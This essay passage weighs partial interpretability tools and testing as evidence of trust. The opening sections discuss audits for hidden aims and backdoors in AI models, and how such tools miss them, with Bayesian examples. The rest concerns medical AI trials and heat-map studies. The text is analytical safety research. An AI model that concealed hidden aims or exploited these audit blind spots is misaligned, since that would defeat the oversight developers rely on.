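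An incomplete tool can be good at showing that a model has a hidden aim and still be nearly useless for showing that it has none. Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. Let p be the chance of a hidden aim before the audit, d the tool's detection rate and f its false alarm rate. Then

chance after an alarm = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)
chance after silence = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden aim, so p is 10%. A tool detects 15% of hidden aims, roughly the success rate of the agent with an NLA, and falsely flags 0.1% of the other models. It will flag 15 models with hidden aims and about one without. A flag therefore raises the chance that a model has a hidden aim from 10% to 94%. But the tool won't flag the other 85 models with hidden aims or about 899 models without them, so the absence of a flag lowers the chance only to 8.6%.

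An alarm is strong evidence here only because false alarms are so rare. If the tool flagged 5% of harmless models, it would give 45 false alarms and 15 correct ones, so a flagged model would have a 25% chance of having a hidden aim. NLAs and the Jacobian lens probably produce too many false leads to prove anything on their own. Auditors can reduce false alarms by following up each lead, as they did with the Russian answers, but they have no lead to follow when a tool misses a hidden aim.

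Using several weak tools can make the absence of an alarm more informative, but only if the tools miss different hidden aims. The table shows the results of applying three tools to the same 1,000 models, each with a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 2%. It compares tools whose errors are independent with tools that always make the same errors.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
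|---|---|---|
| Hidden aims that all three tools miss | 12.5 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Chance of a hidden aim if all three are silent | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Chance of a hidden aim if all three give an alarm | 99.9% | 74% |

If the tools all make the same errors, the second and third add nothing. Real tools share some errors but not all. Suppose 20 of 100 hidden aims are invisible to every tool because they never become active during the audit. Then no number of tools can find more than 80.

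NLAs and the Jacobian lens probably share many errors because both read the same activations and depend on concepts that a model can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, even if another method can find it in the activations. Behavioural tests are more likely to fail for different reasons, so they can add more to an NLA than a second method of reading activations would.

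### A useful layer or false assurance

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to think that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can easily fake its outputs but faking its internal processing would be much harder. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that interpretability also lacks the reliability that critics demand of behavioural tests. To show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, researchers would have to know that they hadn't missed one, and nobody can say whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough.

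Nanda still wants auditors to use interpretability as one layer among several. He calls it a "source of de-correlated signal", and the calculation above requires that independence. He would combine it with methods that need no access to activations, such as honeypots, reading or editing a model's written reasoning, and questioning many copies separately to look for inconsistencies. Even if a capable model could evade each method, evading all of them would be harder and riskier.

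One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around the problem of missed mechanisms by running only that part, which would exclude any deception in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. A third thought that reading activations might be more valuable for commercial models than experiments suggest. Developers train commercial models heavily to seem friendly, while the models with planted aims used in experiments have had much less of this training, so simply questioning them may work unrealistically well.

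The main danger of a partial tool is that people will trust it too much when it finds nothing. In the first example, a developer who believed that the tool detected 99% of hidden aims would take a negative result to mean a 0.1% chance of a hidden aim, when the true figure was 8.6%. The developer might then release a model that needed more tests, or give it access that it should not have. *Verbalizable Representations* explicitly makes no claim that monitoring with the Jacobian lens would be sufficient.

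A developer could avoid this mistake by using the tool's true detection rate, but no one knows that rate for real hidden aims. The 12% to 15% figure comes from repeated audits of a single model, whose objective researchers had planted and could describe in a sentence. An aim that arose by accident might be vaguer, or active only in rare situations. To measure how often a tool misses such aims, researchers would need ordinary models whose hidden aims they already knew.

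## Breast cancer screening: trusting a system that is tested but not explained

Doctors who screen for breast cancer get better feedback on their mistakes than safety auditors do. Many of the tumours they miss cause symptoms before the next screening, so researchers can count them and judge a screening system by its results, even if nobody understands how it works. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested an AI system this way.

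### The Swedish trial

The researchers randomly assigned the women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breasts. In the AI group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. Radiologists made all the final decisions.

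Transpara is a convolutional neural network, a type of network often used for images. Its developers trained it on more than 200,000 mammograms, but the detailed training data are proprietary, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The source code is also secret, so independent researchers could not have looked for circuits in the network.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers that doctors diagnosed over the next two years or before the next screening.

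| | AI group | Standard group |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers with 44% fewer readings and practically no more false alarms. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

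The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is hard to interpret because finding tumours early and finding harmless ones both raise the percentage. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, but doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Some of the extra 65 are probably tumours that the AI helped to find early, whose counterparts in the standard group will turn up at later screenings. Others may be tumours that would never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade tumours that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which is reassuring, but two years of follow-up can't show how many of the extra tumours were harmless.

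### What the radiologists saw

Radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score of every mammogram. If the score was 8 or higher, the program could also mark suspicious areas and score each one. These marks are a very limited explanation, since they show where the program found something but not why it was suspicious. Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram without the marks first and turn them on at the end.

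The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues write in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's first report, that they hoped to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Radiologists may search a mammogram more carefully if they know it is high-risk, and raise fewer false alarms if they know it is low-risk. The scores were informative enough to justify this. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 5,000 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, and in more than 1 in 4 of those the program placed in the top 1%.

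The radiologists often overruled the program. They were told to call back every woman in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of these women. The trial therefore tested the program combined with experienced doctors, and its results may not hold for the program alone. The trial also can't show how much the marks helped, because no group received scores without them.

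### The case for trusting what works

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible explanations, on the other hand, have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was wrong.

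London concludes that where doctors understand causes poorly, careful testing matters more than explanation. If an opaque model detects more disease than a readable one, insisting on the readable one means missing disease in some patients. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". But he also wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate. He wants developers to test it on data from several places, compare it with normal care and keep checking it afterwards.

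London applies this to the model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. He thinks the danger lies in using its predictions for a decision that nobody had validated, such as who needs treatment. This explains the error well, but a trial of that decision could have detected it only by putting patients at risk. Someone who could read the asthma rule could have prevented the trial.

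Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more formal defence called computational reliabilism. Durán had developed it with Formanek for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). According to this view, a doctor is justified in believing a system's output if the system is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can establish this:

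- checks against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether a result depends on an arbitrary feature of the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools can't solve the problem of opacity because they are opaque themselves. A doctor who doubts the network would also have to decide whether to trust a heat map from a second algorithm. This argument goes a little too far, since researchers can test an explanation by changing the part of the model or image it identifies and watching the output. But that test is itself a check of reliability, so even people who want explanations need testing first.

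Even when doctors are justified in believing a system's output, they still have to decide what to do. If a reliable system warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection, one doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the warning and are trying to be safe. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors and patients to weigh the options even when the output deserves trust.

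### What a good record leaves out

A record of past success can become outdated. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a system that has correctly learned to predict severe cancers in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later, the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the system still predicts severe cancers there, and some patients have surgery they don't need. The error is hard to notice, because a surgeon who removes a harmless tumour never finds out that it would have stayed harmless. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials, and not the reliability indicators Durán and Jongsma list, can reveal such overtreatment.

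The Swedish trial was randomised, but its scope was also limited, because all the radiologists worked at one centre and used one make of mammography machine and one version of Transpara. A later version might behave differently, so Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms and run updated programs on them. They also say that any clinic using such a system needs to monitor its performance.

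An average can hide poor results for a small group. The researchers found a consistent improvement across ages and levels of breast density, but they had no data on ethnicity. Suppose 21 of the 420 cancers in the AI group, or 5%, occurred in women from one ethnic minority, and screening found only 60% of these instead of 80.5%. It would have found about four fewer cancers, lowering the overall figure by one percentage point. Nobody would notice that drop, because the margin of error is about four points in each direction.

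When a trial reveals a possible weakness, it may not reveal the cause. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, while those in the standard group found 40. This difference could easily be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues mention a smaller Spanish study with a similar pattern, but also a study of past mammograms that did not support the idea that AI gives these cancers low scores. If the weakness is real, the program could be missing the tumours, or radiologists could be paying less attention to mammograms with low scores, and the two problems would need different remedies.

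High accuracy on test data isn't enough to make a system reliable either. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of a network that sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with a measured accuracy of about 95%. The accuracy held up when its developers changed the network's design and retrained it. Durán argues that the network's output still can't justify believing that someone is a criminal, because facial traits give no grounds for that conclusion. Computational reliabilism therefore requires more than accuracy, including agreement with what experts already know about the subject.

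### A pneumonia detector that could recognise hospitals

A medical model can score well for a bad reason. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, and about 1% from the other. On new X-rays from the same two systems, the network ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 93% of the time. On X-rays from a third system, this fell to about 82%.

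The researchers suspected that the network was using signs of where each X-ray came from. Someone who ignored the lungs and ranked every X-ray from the first system above every X-ray from the second would have scored 86%. A network the researchers trained to identify the hospital system was right more than 99.9% of the time. Heat maps of its decisions highlighted the corners of the images, including a metal marker that staff place beside the patient. In another experiment, the researchers widened the difference in pneumonia rates between the two systems. The pneumonia detector then did better on X-rays from those systems but not on X-rays from elsewhere, as one would expect if it relied on the source of the image.

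Testing at another hospital exposed the problem, and the heat maps helped identify a cue that could cause it. Neither method would have been enough alone, because the drop in performance could have had many causes, such as different patients or equipment, and a heat map of a single X-ray might have looked like a harmless oddity.

### Explanations at the bedside

Doctors might catch such errors if they could see what influenced each of a model's decisions. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely each of three diagnoses was. The clinicians saw some cases without AI, some with advice from a reasonably accurate model, and some with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased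 model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. The table shows how advice changed this.

| Advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

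Clinicians relied on the biased models enough to do much worse than they would have done alone, and the heat maps did not reliably prevent this. The difference in accuracy between using the biased models with and without heat maps was about two points, which was not statistically significant. Even an improvement of about seven points, the most favourable end of the margin of error, would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

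Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To recognise the problem from these maps, a clinician had to notice that the model was relying on bone, realise that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. An explanation can be faithful to a model and still fail to help a busy reader who sees it for one patient at a time. Zech and colleagues had an easier task, because they already suspected a shortcut and could compare many images.

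Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues warned in 2021 that current explanation methods offer a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. A heat map may show that a model used part of a lung, but not whether it responded to signs of disease or to something irrelevant there. Doctors tend to assume that the model used what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, and see explanations as more useful to developers and auditors who study a model's general behaviour.

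Newer evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. With the heat map, they got about seven more of the 875 readings right, a difference that was not statistically significant. The surgeons saw the three conditions in the same order, so some of the gain with the prediction could have come from taking a second look.

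Another of the eight studies compared types of explanation. Its 118 participants reported more understanding, trust and satisfaction with counterfactual images than with LIME and a similar method. Counterfactual images show how a picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer. But the participants were not medical experts, and Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam answers suggested that people can trust a system more without becoming better at judging when it is wrong.

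Some studies do report that explanations make clinicians more accurate. But in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all of the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that simply persuaded people to agree would have improved accuracy as much as one that helped them think. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to include wrong advice, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

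### Evidence that connects a model to the disease

Doctors may learn nothing about a disease from a model that predicts it accurately, even if they understand how the model works. Sullivan (2019) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main limit on our understanding of a phenomenon is a lack of evidence connecting the model to it, which she calls "link uncertainty", and that the model's opacity matters much less. One of her examples is a network that predicted future illnesses, such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes, from medical records more accurately than competing models. Seeing every weight in that network wouldn't establish whether the patterns it uses are related to how the illnesses develop.

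The face classifier and the mammography program are both opaque networks that sort images. But decades of pathology connect certain shapes and calcium deposits in the breast with tumours, and a biopsy can confirm each case. No comparable science connects the distance between someone's eyes with crime. A complete circuit diagram of the face classifier would show how it measured faces but would not justify its conclusions about criminals.

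In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) summarises Sullivan's view that a model can provide only a "how-possibly" explanation, which describes how something might work, until researchers reduce link uncertainty. Some philosophers object that explaining why a phenomenon occurs takes more than this, and that scientists can't do it with a model they don't understand. The objection has some force in medicine. A doctor may learn from Transpara that a mammogram resembles earlier cancers, but if the program has found a new early sign of disease, researchers will have to identify that sign before they can study it.

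In later work, Sullivan (2022) argues that when a model's mistakes would be more harmful, people should demand both stronger external validation and more transparency about the inferences the model makes.

### When a partial explanation should change trust

A trial is the right way to find out whether screening with AI finds more cancers, raises more false alarms or saves radiologists' time. No explanation of Transpara could have answered these questions, because the results also depended on how 16 radiologists reacted to its scores. But few medical AI systems have evidence this good. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit from systems that flag findings in breast screening and colonoscopy, both tested in randomised trials. The Swedish result doesn't justify trusting a system without such evidence just because it is also a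 neural network that reads medical images.

Answering questions about causes requires explanations. If Transpara does miss more lobular cancers, a trial can measure the shortfall, but developers who want to correct it need to know what the program responds to. A clinic with different equipment also needs to know whether the program depends on something that the clinic's images lack. The clinic could run a new trial instead, but that takes years, and any failure would harm patients in the meantime.

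A plausible heat map should raise trust only slightly, because wrong answers can come with plausible heat maps too. Suppose 30% of the mammograms that a program flags show cancer. The heat map covers a plausible area in 90% of the mammograms with cancer, but also in 80% of the false alarms. A plausible heat map then raises the chance of cancer from 30% to only about 33%. An implausible one changes it more, lowering it to about 18%, but that risk is still too high for a doctor to ignore.

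A partial explanation deserves more weight if it makes a risky prediction that proves correct. If someone claims that a program recognises tumours by their irregular edges, researchers can smooth the edges in test images and see whether the scores fall. They can also cover the markers in the corners and check that the scores stay the same. If the explanation passed both tests, there would be good reason to expect the program to work on unfamiliar equipment, but it would still need to be tested there.

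Evidence that a model relies on an irrelevant cue should lower trust in it, even if the rest of the model is unexplained. How far trust should fall depends on where the model will be used. A detector that relies on hospital markers may keep its measured accuracy at the hospitals that tested it, as long as their patients and procedures stay the same. That measurement is very weak evidence of how accurate the detector would be at a hospital with different markers.
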